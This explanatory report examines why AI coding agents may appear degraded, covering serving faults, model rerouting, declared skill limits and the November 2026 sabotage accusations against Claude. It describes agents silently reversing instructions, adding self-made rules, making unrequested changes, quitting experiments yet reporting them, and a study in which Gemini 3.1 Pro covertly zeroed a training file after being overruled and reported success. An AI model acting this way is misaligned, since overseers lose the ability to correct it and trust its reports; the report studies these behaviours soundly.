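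The disclosure was easy to miss. The launch post, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, opens with software migrations, black-hole physics and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, then turns to price and speed. It says that Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but mentions no limit on research skills before the summary of safety and alignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reviews what he calls the official pitch, including the price, speed, testimonials and robots, without mentioning the limit. He reads these announcements closely for a living, so an ordinary customer could easily have overlooked it too.

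The system card runs to 264 pages, but its summary of how Anthropic trained the model seems unlikely to contain the method. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences between that section and earlier versions. The corresponding section of the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the sources of the training data, the removal of duplicates and the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. It mentions no skill that the company had held back. Anthropic is normally this brief about training. *Behold Mythos!* lists training data and methods among the things the company left undisclosed about Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

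"Limited in training" could describe several procedures. Anthropic could have left out practice tasks in which the model writes a kernel, times it and earns a reward for speed. It could have filtered expert kernel code from the text the model learned from. Or it could have trained the full skill and then trained it away. The first seems most likely, because it takes little effort and probably disturbs other abilities least, but neither Arbus's reply nor the launch wording shows which procedure Anthropic used.

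The disclosure answers the charge of secrecy, since Anthropic published the limit on the day of release, but it is much less help to someone choosing a model. Anthropic's advice, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is to use Opus 5.5 for most work and keep Fable 5.2 for the most demanding technical projects. A difficult kernel sounds like such a project, yet by Arbus's account the engineer would gain little by moving up to Fable 5.2. A line in the guide to choosing a model would help her more than a paragraph in a launch post. She would also need a list of the limited skills, because "some" and "like" leave open how many there are besides kernels.

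### The scores that exist

Nobody seems to have published a test that compares Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and a rival such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same kernel tasks. The claim that Fable 5.2 is about level with Opus 5.5 therefore relies on Anthropic's own account.

Anthropic used to run a test of this kind, on speeding up kernels, as one of its automated tasks for AI research. In the September card, Anthropic explained that it had not run those tasks for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of them. None of the capability benchmarks in the card's table of contents is a kernel benchmark by name. Dropping the old tasks makes sense if the aim is to spot dangerous progress, since a test that every new model passes reveals little. But it also ended a public series of scores in which a later drop would have shown up.

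The nearest substitute is one of the tests that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran on Mythos 5.1 before its release. The test was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Faster kernels are one way to win, along with better training methods and settings. METR found Mythos 5.1 "markedly better" at the test than Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for similar tasks.

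That result is about the model before Fable 5.2, but it is relevant to the later limit. METR observed that Mythos 5.1, like other leading models, was especially strong on tasks with a clear, continuous measure of success and plentiful feedback. Kernel writing fits this description almost perfectly. Without a limit, one would expect Fable 5.2 to be very good at it, so a mediocre result would be more surprising in kernel writing than in open-ended research, for example.

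It is unclear whether customers lost anything they already had, because Arbus compared Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5, not with Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 could be worse at kernel code than Fable 5.1, or it could merely lack an improvement it would otherwise have had. Running the same tasks on both models would settle this, but that is possible only while Anthropic keeps Fable 5.1 available.

A tie with Opus 5.5 would not by itself show that the skill had been deliberately limited, because a higher-tier model can fail to beat a lower one on a particular skill for ordinary reasons. Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 shows minimal gains over Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and trails it on a few, including two in which a judge assesses finished professional work. Mythos 5.1 had likewise scored slightly worse than the cheaper Opus 5 on CoBench, Anthropic's internal test of diagnosing real faults in its own systems.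 Anthropic suggested this was because Mythos tended to run shorter investigations on the same budget.

### An earlier case: Opus 5 and cybersecurity

Anthropic had already withheld a skill from a model a few months earlier, and some scores are available for that case. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the company intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of training for Opus 5, released in July 2026.

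The September card offers a rough view of the effect. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 and Opus 5 scored 160.73, with margins of error that overlap almost entirely. Yet Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests in the card. One would expect this pattern if the vendor had withheld that subject from one of the models. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the models differ in other ways and Mythos 5.1 may simply be unusually good at cybersecurity. One could look for the same pattern in kernel work, but the corresponding figures are missing.

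Opus 5 still had some cybersecurity ability even though cybersecurity tasks were left out of its training. Anthropic's model card reports large gains in agentic coding over Opus 4.8, and a model that understands code well can work out a lot about how to attack it. Anthropic evidently thought so too, because it kept a classifier on Opus 5 that sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. If kernels follow the same pattern, Fable 5.2 should write decent ones and fall short mainly on the final, most difficult speed gains. If it couldn't produce a working kernel at all, that would need another explanation.

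The Opus 5 case also shows how users can benefit when a vendor withholds a skill. Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards interrupt people less often than Fable 5's did. Anthropic said in September that Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, and that it had given Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because of its greater cyber capability. A less capable model needs less protection, so fewer harmless requests trigger its safeguards. The drawback is that the vendor can't easily make exceptions. Anthropic can relax a classifier for a vetted hospital or security firm, but it can't give one customer a skill left out of training without supplying a different model.

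### A missing skill and a switched-off one

A withheld skill is missing for every user and every phrasing of a request, so ordinary benchmarks are more trustworthy here than they were under June's hidden safeguard. If a tester finds that Fable 5.2 writes weak kernels, customers are getting weak kernels too, and the tester doesn't have to consider whether the test triggered a detector.

Giving the model help in the prompt should also help distinguish the two explanations. If the model lacks practice, a worked example of a fast kernel or a list of timings may improve its next attempt. If a detector triggers the degradation, it should be at least as likely to fire when the prompt contains more detail about the kernel. This evidence is only suggestive, because good examples help almost any model, but improvement that depends on teaching the model points more towards a missing skill than improvement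 that depends on hiding the task's purpose.

One case falls between the two. A vendor could train a model to write slow kernels only when the request mentions language models, and fast ones otherwise. Nothing would then change while the model was being served, since the detector would in effect be part of the weights, but for the user it would still be triggered degradation. Arbus's first reply, that Anthropic doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", would be literally true of such a model, and so would the statement that Anthropic had limited a skill in training. In a longer post two days later, he ruled this case out more directly, writing that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". Anyone who doubts this can test it, since a model trained this way would do better on the same kernel if the request didn't mention language models.

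### Whether the complaints fit

The complaints that Pearl collected contain little about kernels, and none includes a kernel, a running time or the name of a chip. Schirano, who complained of sabotage at every stage of machine-learning research, wrote that he had built a tool to send such work to two other models, Astra and Neon. A limit on kernel skills could explain a slow kernel in his project, but not trouble at every stage, unless the limited skills go well beyond kernels, which Anthropic's wording doesn't exclude. Switching to other models could have given him a useful comparison, but Pearl reports no side-by-side results.

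A model that lacks a skill still attempts the task rather than refusing it, but produces something worse than an expert would. A Reddit user quoted in the same article, however, believes that something in the models "refuses" to build anything that might compete with them.

The engineer's kernel was correct but slow, a second attempt was no better, and she saw no notice. A withheld skill and a hard task would explain this equally well. To tell them apart, she should give the same task to Opus 5.5 and a rival model, with the same files, GPU and number of attempts. If the rival writes a much faster kernel and the two Claude models perform about the same, Arbus's statement explains what she saw. If Opus 5.5 clearly beats Fable 5.2 over many such tasks, the declared limit doesn't fully explain the gap, and she should next check how her requests reach the model and what settings they use.

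## Rule out faults, changed settings and rerouting

Before the engineer blames a hidden detector for her slow kernel, she needs to rule out an ordinary problem somewhere between her keyboard and the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both investigated waves of complaints about declining quality and published their findings. In most of these cases nobody had meant to make the model worse, but to users the decline looked much like a deliberate one.

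### Three faults at once, August and September 2025

The routing error of August 2025 was one of three overlapping faults on Anthropic's servers. It began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spreads requests across servers (load balancing), and two days later the share peaked at 16%. According to Anthropic, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

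A fault can reach that many users while affecting few requests, because each user sends so many. If a fraction *p* of requests goes astray at random, the chance that a user who sends *n* requests is hit at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.8%, the chance of at least one misrouted request reaches 30% after 45 requests, which a coding tool can send in an afternoon. The same fault would barely change a benchmark score. Even if every misrouted answer had been wrong, a score of 70% would have fallen only to 69.4%.

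From 25 August, a misconfiguration caused the servers that use Google's TPU chips to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got replies with a Thai or Chinese word in the middle, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

A repair exposed the remaining fault. At each step the software has to find the most probable next tokens, and to save time Anthropic's TPU code used an approximate method, which the engineers expected to err only on very improbable ones. In December 2024 they patched around the number-format mismatch that sometimes dropped the most probable token. In late August 2025 they shipped what they thought was a proper fix and removed the patch, which had been hiding a bug in the approximate method. The method then sometimes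 returned completely wrong candidates, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5, saw signs of it on Opus 3, and never reproduced it on Sonnet 4.

Anthropic's own tests missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the unreported conversations they needed to see. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic did not run them continuously on the live system. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with the load-balancing change made that day.

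Anthropic's denial that it lowers quality under load is about its policy, so it can be true even if quality does vary with load. Batch sizes normally grow with traffic, so the approximate-method bug could have made answers worse at busy hours without anyone intending it. A user who noticed that Claude was worse in the afternoon might have been seeing a real but unintended effect.

### The session logs of spring 2026

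In early April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, complained on the code-sharing site GitHub that nobody could trust Claude with complex engineering any more. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified her from the account she used. The logs behind the complaint came from a developer who publishes as benvanik, and Claude wrote the text, though press reports credit Laurenzo with the analysis. For *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude go through 6,852 Claude Code session files from 30 January to 1 April. They contained 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which a model reads or edits a file or runs a command.

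The main measure, the number of files Claude read per edit, fell from 6.6 in the two weeks ending 12 February to 2.0 in the two weeks starting 8 March. Over the same period, the share of edits to files Claude hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and the user interrupted it about six times as often per tool call. These figures measure how Claude worked rather than whether its code was correct, but a programmer who edits files without reading them will introduce errors, and the interruptions suggest that Claude did so.

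The weekly figures are more informative when set beside the dates of Anthropic's changes.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Change by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 starts deciding for itself how long to reason (9 February) |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort drops from high to medium (4 March) |
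| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Caching bug begins (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Most of the fall had happened by mid-February, before any of the causes that Anthropic later named.

The analysis has weaknesses, some of which Claude noted in the text. The user had gone from one to three sessions at a time to more than five, spread over ten projects, and different work can need different amounts of reading. The baseline is also small. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 1,200 edits in the good period, against about 15,000 in the bad one. Earlier logs would have helped, but Claude had deleted most of January's.

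Two other figures have more serious flaws. The analysis counts 173 occasions after 8 March when a script detected Claude trying to stop early or disown a failure, and none before. But benvanik wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so it could hardly have detected earlier cases. The estimate that costs rose 122-fold from February to March relies on a February count of 1,498 requests to the model for 5,608 user prompts. Every prompt needs at least one request, so many requests must be missing from the February count.

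### Anthropic's first answer and its second

Claude's text attributed the collapse in quality to reduced reasoning and dated it to early March, when Claude Code stopped showing the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change", meaning that the model still reasoned but the tool no longer displayed it. He attributed the fall in reasoning before March to the February change that let the model choose how long to think, and to the lower effort default. The default can't explain a fall in February, because Anthropic changed it in March.

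Some of Anthropic's early replies made the complaints sound like a misunderstanding, and Fortune (2026) reports that users felt "gaslit". Within hours, though, Cherny had examined feedback from five sessions that one user had sent him, all run at high effort. Posting again as bcherny, he wrote that Claude had invented facts, such as a version number, on exactly the turns where it had done no reasoning. He suggested turning off the feature that let the model choose how much to reason. The user tried this and still got poor results.

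On 23 April Anthropic published a fuller account of the three causes already described. It shows how hard an accidental fault can be to detect. In one case, Anthropic had meant to delete older reasoning once, to reduce the computing needed to resume a session after an hour's break. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug also increased the computing needed for each request, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits faster. The faulty code had passed human and automated review, and two unrelated experiments kept Anthropic's staff from seeing the problem in their own copies of the tool. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause after it began investigating.

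Such a bug could also look like deliberate sabotage of AI research. People who train models often start a run, leave it for an hour or two, and come back to the same session, so they would trigger the bug far more often than people writing web pages. They would be correct in saying that Claude got worse whenever they worked on machine learning.

The instruction to be brief told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations after the complaints. It removed the instruction on 20 April, four days after shipping it.

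### Which parts of the users' case held up

The users were right that Claude Code had become worse, that less reasoning was part of the cause, and that the effort setting was easy to miss. Cherny said a pop-up had announced the change, but Anthropic found that most users stayed on the medium default. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, adds that some paying users of the desktop app and of Cowork, a related product, could not change the setting.

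The theory that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load had much weaker support. The analyst argued for it in his reply to bcherny, accusing the company of hiding the reasoning so that nobody would notice. He estimated reasoning length at each hour of the day from a field that stays in the logs when the text is hidden. By this estimate, off-peak hours had *less* reasoning than working hours after 8 March, whereas rationing by load should have left them with more. The most extreme hourly value comes from 13 samples. Claude's text gives 5 p.m. as the worst hour, although its figure for 7 p.m. is lower.

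Anthropic's April account leaves the February drop unexplained. Of the three causes it gives, one began on 26 March and another on 16 April, so these two can account for very little in logs that end on 1 April. The third, a change to the default effort level, came after most of the decline. The arrival of Opus 4.6, its freedom to choose how long to reason, or a change in the user's own work could each have produced the February drop, but the account covers none of them. Anthropic also said the problem was in its coding tool, Claude Code, and that the API was unaffected, yet a few commenters on Hacker News reported the same decline through other harnesses. They offered no measurements, so this is weak evidence, but a user who saw the problem outside Claude Code can't rely on the April account to explain it.

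A published postmortem can therefore be accurate about what it covers and still leave out some of what users noticed, but none of this suggests a plan to weaken the model.

### OpenAI looks for a fault in Codex

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, grew after the GPT-5-Codex model launched in September 2025. OpenAI took engineers off other work for a week to look for the cause. It moved its own staff onto the same setup as customers, removed more than 60 internal feature switches, and traced individual complaints to the machine that produced the answer. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported a collection of small faults rather than a single large one.

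Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI retired it. A sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. A more common problem was compaction, which happens when a long session nearly fills the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Codex then has the model summarise the conversation, clears it, and continues from the summary. More sessions used compaction than before, and tests confirmed that performance fell with each round. Users had also been connecting more outside tools to Codex, and OpenAI advised them to keep their setups simple. So part of the decline came from how people used Codex, with no change to the model.

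OpenAI's investigation of Codex missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch traces it to a security measure that ran every time Codex started, in versions released from 1 October 2025. He reported it on 8 January 2026 with a way to reproduce it, and a fix followed the next day. OpenAI had tested every version from 0.40 onwards and found that they performed equally well, although the fault first appeared in version 0.43. Perhaps it didn't occur on the machines OpenAI used. A vendor's failure to find a cause is therefore weak evidence that users imagined the problem, and an outsider with a reproducible case can sometimes find what the vendor's team missed.

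### When a different model answers

A request can also go to another model altogether. OpenAI has done this deliberately for several reasons, and at least once by accident.

In September 2025 ChatGPT began routing individual messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to models that OpenAI considered better at handling them. The head of ChatGPT said that users could ask ChatGPT which model was active (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* found that users could not turn the routing off and that it was not very clear when it happened. OpenAI wanted the answers to be more careful, but subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o for its style considered them worse.

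The Codex case of February 2026 is closer to the engineer's suspicion. When OpenAI's classifiers detected possible cyberattack work, they sent it from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, which was less capable at such tasks. OpenAI disclosed this in *Cyber Safety*, but at that point only a test version of the command-line tool showed users a notice, with other versions due to follow within days. Until they did, this was covert degradation by the definition used for Fable 5, because OpenAI intended flagged users to get a weaker model and many of them saw no notice at the time. The degradation was also triggered, though not always by individual requests, because some checks applied to a whole account. A flagged developer could therefore get the weaker model for harmless work too, even after changing the topic.

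This rerouting left a trace that outsiders could find, unlike the hidden safeguard in Fable 5. On 12 February a developer noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. He turned on its logs and found GPT-5.2 named in the response, as he wrote in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

A fault caused rerouting in August 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that it had unintentionally moved about 3% of turns on its Pro and Thinking settings to a small model, GPT-5.5-mini, according to a subscriber's post, *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*. One user in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026) found that the app still labelled a message as GPT-5.6 even though a different model had answered. Others identified the model that had answered from their browser's network log, which listed it under "resolved_model_slug", separately from the model they had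 requested.

The same substitution can have other causes. A subscriber in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* first got the small model without explanation, and days later saw a banner about suspicious activity on his account. Vaughan (2026), in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, writes that ChatGPT moves subscribers to a mini model without notice after 160 messages in three hours. ChatGPT may in fact give notice, since another user in the August thread found it odd that no usage-limit notice had appeared. Resellers also reroute traffic. GitHub (2026) automatically redirected its customers' GPT-5.3-Codex traffic during an outage in July 2026.

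A user can therefore show that they got a weaker model much more easily than they can show that the vendor intended it. They can confirm which model they got from the log within minutes, but to establish intent they need to know whether a classifier, a quota, a security check or a bug made the switch.

### Benchmark scores that belong to two models

Professional testers had the same difficulty with Fable 5 in June 2026, even though its safeguards were visible. When Claude Code switched a task from Fable to Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. A tester who collected only the answers would have credited Fable with Opus's work. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts the fallback rate on one test, ProgramBench, at 100%. Anthropic's own figures also mixed the two models' work. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable's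 attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, switched to Opus partway through.

The testing firm Vals AI published Fable's scores both with Opus answering the questions Fable refused and with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score on the firm's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and Fable's rank from second to 94th. A customer who looked only at the overall index would have concluded that fallbacks didn't matter, even though a biologist would have found Fable close to useless.

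Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, gives some idea of how much a switch lowers performance. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus took over some or all of the work. The diverted tasks don't seem to have been harder, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same whether they were included (24.0%) or excluded (23.8%). The drop therefore probably came from the change of model.

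This affects the engineer's planned comparison of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. If the two write equally fast kernels, the limited training Anthropic described would explain the tie. But so would a classifier that sent her Fable requests to Opus, in which case she would be comparing Opus with itself. She has to exclude fallbacks before she can conclude anything about Fable from a tie.

### What to check, and in what order

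The quickest checks come first, along with any that could invalidate later ones. She should record and date each result, because settings and safeguards change.

1. Look up the model name in the response data or the tool's log, and don't rely on the label in the app. A different name explains the weak answer at once, though not why the switch happened. The expected name rules out a declared substitution but not a changed setting. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2* (2026), a Japanese developer's article, makes this point about Opus 4.8: the evidence didn't support a secret change of weights under the same name, but the software and settings around the model could still change. If she doubts the name itself, she will need statistical tests of the endpoint.

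2. Search the whole session log for fallback events, including switches partway through a task. On the API she should also look for refusals and error codes, because a harness may retry on another model without showing her. She should set aside every affected run before comparing scores.

3. Find the tool's version and compare it with the release notes. In Claude Code the command is `claude --version`, and Anthropic's *Changelog* lists changes by version and date. Someone who was still running a version older than 2.1.101 in mid-April 2026, for example, still had the caching bug. If the weakness began on the day of an update, she can try the previous version.

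4. Set the reasoning effort explicitly instead of accepting the default, and use the same level for every model she compares. If the model decides for itself how long to reason, she should also run the task with that feature off, where the tool allows it.

5. Remove whatever she has added to the system prompt, such as project instructions and connected tools. She usually can't edit the vendor's part, but the release notes may mention changes to it. If the kernel improves, she can put her additions back one at a time, much as Anthropic's engineers did with their own prompt.

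6. Start a new session that contains only the kernel task and the files it needs. If this works and the old session doesn't, the likely causes are compaction, lost reasoning or an early mistake that the model kept building on.

7. Read the vendor's status page, and read it again a few weeks later. In Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report for that summer's faults, the company added Opus 3 to the affected models only on 12 September, more than two weeks after the fault had begun. A clear status page on the day of a bad answer therefore proves little.

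8. Send the same task through the bare API, with the same model, effort and files but without the coding tool. She should do this several times, because single answers vary. If the API produces much faster kernels, the cause is probably in the harness or in the route her subscription uses. If the kernels are equally slow, she can largely set the harness aside, but a serving fault, a withheld skill, the model's own conduct and triggered degradation all remain possible.

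## Rule out the model's own conduct: the sabotage accusations of November 2026

If the engineer's logs name the right model and her settings are in order but her kernel is still slow, the model may have done something she didn't ask for or skipped something she did ask for. Most users who accused Claude of sabotage in November 2026 described this kind of behaviour. In the typical complaint, as summarised in Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), the documentation looked right but the training code did something else, and Claude acknowledged it only under heavy questioning.

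### Four accusations

Pietro Schirano made the broadest accusation and gave the least evidence for it. His post of 24 November, which drew nearly 3 million views according to MadRobot, named no project, task or piece of code. He wrote that Claude would admit "it was a mistake" without explaining itself. He also built a tool, DoNotSabotage, to send his work to other models. The tool shows how annoyed he was, but it doesn't test his accusation.

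A developer who posts as Astropulse and makes AI pixel art gave far more detail. He wrote that he had doubted Schirano until he compared two image models of his own. The one he built with Claude looked worse after 24,000 training steps than the one he built with Google's Gemini Neon did after 4,000. According to Huxiu, an audit of the code found three faults. Claude had frozen the text conditioning, through which a written description guides the picture, although he had told it not to. It had not stored the text embeddings (the descriptions in numerical form) for reuse, so the program recalculated them at every step. The code also ran gradient accumulation four to six times per step, which slowed training.

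Only the freezing clearly explains a worse picture. Recalculating the embeddings wastes time but gives the same numbers. Gradient accumulation, a standard way to save memory, adds up the corrections from several small batches of examples before changing the weights once. Four to six passes per step can be normal, unless he had asked for fewer or the program kept repeating the same batch. But if Claude's version used six fresh batches per step and Neon's used one of the same size, Claude's model had seen 36 times as much data and still looked worse. The comparison is striking enough to justify a proper rerun.

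Astropulse then had Neon audit his other projects. Neon reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched", and Astropulse said that removing Claude's changes made his models generate output 1.6 times faster. Anyone with the code could check that figure, but the speedup alone wouldn't show sabotage, because a second pass for speed often improves a program no matter who wrote it. He would also need to know how much Neon could speed up code written by Neon or by a human.

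A model used to detect sabotage can flag it where there is none. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used a language model to flag sabotage in transcripts of AI agents at work. People read a subset of the flagged transcripts and found that all of those they read were false alarms.

Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI, wrote that Claude had "silently added rules" to his product that ignored users' stated skin-tone preferences, and had deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ. He also posted timestamped extracts. As Pearl reads them, the agent appears to agree to add the race policy, then removes it without reporting the removal.

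If the extracts are accurate, this is the most serious of the four cases, because the agent reversed an instruction and concealed it. It also has the least to do with AI research. A lack of skill would not make a model add a rule and then delete it, but a trained reluctance to sort people by race might. Breunig suspects that defaults from Claude's training are also behind other complaints, about privacy and copyright. Many people would share the reluctance, but if the agent had refused openly, Kozloski would at least have known that it was not following the instruction. The full session could show whether an earlier instruction or a colleague had given the agent a reason for the change.

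The Reddit reports are the hardest to weigh. Many users in a thread about Schirano's post said the same thing had happened to them, and they usually explained it by saying that Anthropic wanted to hold back competitors. But they were looking back at their own failures after reading the accusation. If one in 10,000 of the post's 3 million views led to a comment from someone who had recently had a bad session, there would be 300 such comments even without any sabotage.

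### Anthropic's reply

Edwin Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work or degraded answers about AI research while serving them. His innocent explanations were that Claude makes mistakes that other agents might find, and that "some reports" looked like overcaution, or Claude clinging to rules it had made for itself. According to Cornelißen, Arbus also said that overcaution isn't specific to machine learning and occurs in Opus 5.5, which did not go through the training changes that limited Fable 5.2. Huxiu reports that Anthropic's own staff run into it too.

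Such rules can become established over a long task. An agent whose first test run crashes might write in its notes, "Do not change the data loader." Hours later the tool summarises the session, keeping the rule but not the reason for it. When the user then asks for a faster data loader, the agent works around the old one and produces something slow. The user never gave the rule and may not know it exists. Arbus advised users to have Claude review the rules it has made for itself and remove them.

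Overcaution fits Kozloski's account fairly well, since his extracts appear to show a rule the agent had made for itself. It fits Astropulse's account poorly, because failing to store embeddings looks more like an ordinary mistake than like following a rule too strictly.

If Anthropic described the limit on Fable 5.2's skills accurately, it explains neither case. According to the launch post, which Breunig quotes, the limit covers kernels and the improvement of large language model architectures. An image generator and a dating model should both fall under the traditional machine-learning research that Anthropic exempted. Anthropic also sends requests on a few topics, including kernel work for certain unusual chips, to Opus 5 with a notice. Its documentation warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the `frontier_llm` category. A user who finds that label in the response data has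 triggered a declared safeguard.

Arbus asked affected users to send their session IDs, which Claude Code shows when they type `/status`. The IDs could help Anthropic settle individual cases, but outsiders couldn't check its findings unless users also published the sessions. Cornelißen knew of no independent, reproducible investigation as of 28 November.

### Changes nobody asked for

Breunig, who founded an AI company, offers a more ordinary explanation that probably covers more cases. AI companies train their models to be proactive because users complain when an agent keeps stopping to ask questions, so the agent guesses when its instructions have gaps. This saves time when the user would have made the same guess, but otherwise it looks like incompetence or sabotage.

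*Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) gives a harmless example. Willison gave Fable 5 a screenshot, asked it to find out why a page had an unwanted scrollbar, and walked away from his computer. When he came back, the agent was opening windows in Firefox and then in Safari to reproduce the fault, although he had not told it to use a browser. He was fascinated, but someone running a delicate experiment might have objected to actions they had not asked for.

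Breunig ran into this problem while running experiments with decision models. If he made an offhand remark or noted a question for later, Claude would change many variables in the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and repeat the work.

Suppose the engineer changes the block size of her kernel and asks for a new timing. The agent also switches the number format and updates the compiler. The kernel is now 20% slower, and she can't tell which of the three changes caused this. To separate their effects fully, she would need to time all eight combinations of old and new settings. For a kernel this might take minutes, but if each run trained a model for a day, it would take eight days of computing.

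Breunig largely fixed the problem by giving Claude written rules for experiments: start from observations and change one variable at a time. Such rules would be unlikely to get around a vendor's hidden safeguard. He also had similar trouble with OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese GLM models. Even "abliterated" models, whose trained guardrails have been removed, behave this way, which suggests that the problem can occur without Anthropic's safeguards. This is one user's experience rather than a measurement, but the fix is easy to try.

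He doesn't claim that Fable 5.2 is good at this work. On one benchmark of AI development that he cites, it scores below GLM-5.3, as one might expect given Anthropic's limits. But he thought the evidence didn't substantiate the further claim that Claude was secretly planting faults. By 27 November the accusers had published screenshots and anecdotes, but he had seen no full traces or experiments that others could repeat.

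### Stopping before the experiment

An agent can also spoil research by giving up. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's system card, that Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. Users of Fable 5.2, which shares Mythos 5.2's weights, may see the same behaviour.

The percentage alone doesn't show whether quitting was a failure, because that depends on how those tests were designed. Quitting was a failure if only an experiment could answer the question, but it may have been sensible if the budget was too small or the answer was already in the files. The percentage also isn't a rate for everyday research. Anthropic reported it in its own card, which does count against secrecy.

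METR (2026), an outside tester, judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its performance on the NanoGPT Speedrun, METR's model-training test. If Claude sabotaged machine-learning work at every stage, it should have done badly on that test. However, METR tested an early snapshot, so the released model could differ. The two results are also compatible, because every attempt at a speedrun gets a clear score, while in open-ended research the agent has to decide for itself whether another experiment is worthwhile.

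Early stopping is easy to check. A real run leaves logs, output files and a record of the processor's use. If the agent's summary describes an experiment but none of these exists, the agent has reported work it didn't do. The user can prove this without knowing why the agent did it.

### When a model undermines the work itself

Models can also sabotage work without instruction from the vendor, at least in simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, placed twelve models from several companies in a fictional AI laboratory. Each acted as a research agent on a project to remove certain internal representations from a model during training. The agent's files and messages showed that it had objected to the latest experiment because it thought the experiment would stop that model from withdrawing consent,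 and that the project lead had overruled the objection.

In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro discovered that the training program would load a saved file of target vectors without checking it against the approved ones. It supplied a file of the right shape with every number set to zero. The training ran for three hours and finished normally, but removed nothing. Gemini reported success in its summary and didn't mention the file. This resembles what Claude's accusers describe, where the documentation looks right but the code does something else.

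The researchers ran the scenario 20 times per model, and another model sorted the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, by making an unauthorised backup. The other ten models, including all five Claude models, never interfered covertly. Many interfered openly, placing a hold on the job or changing files and telling the team. Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and GPT-5.5 in seven.

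Twenty runs per model give only rough estimates. The 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is about 34% to 74% after 11 covert cases in 20 runs, and 0% to about 16% after none. The researchers had also searched for a scenario that would provoke misbehaviour, refining it mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. Gemini produced text suggesting it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model.

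The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested four Claude models (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) on a much wider range of tasks. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers 297 scenarios in which the models worked alone as research agents inside an AI company. The testers found no spontaneous sabotage. Their automated judge flagged a few cases, but human reviewers attributed these to the judge's errors.

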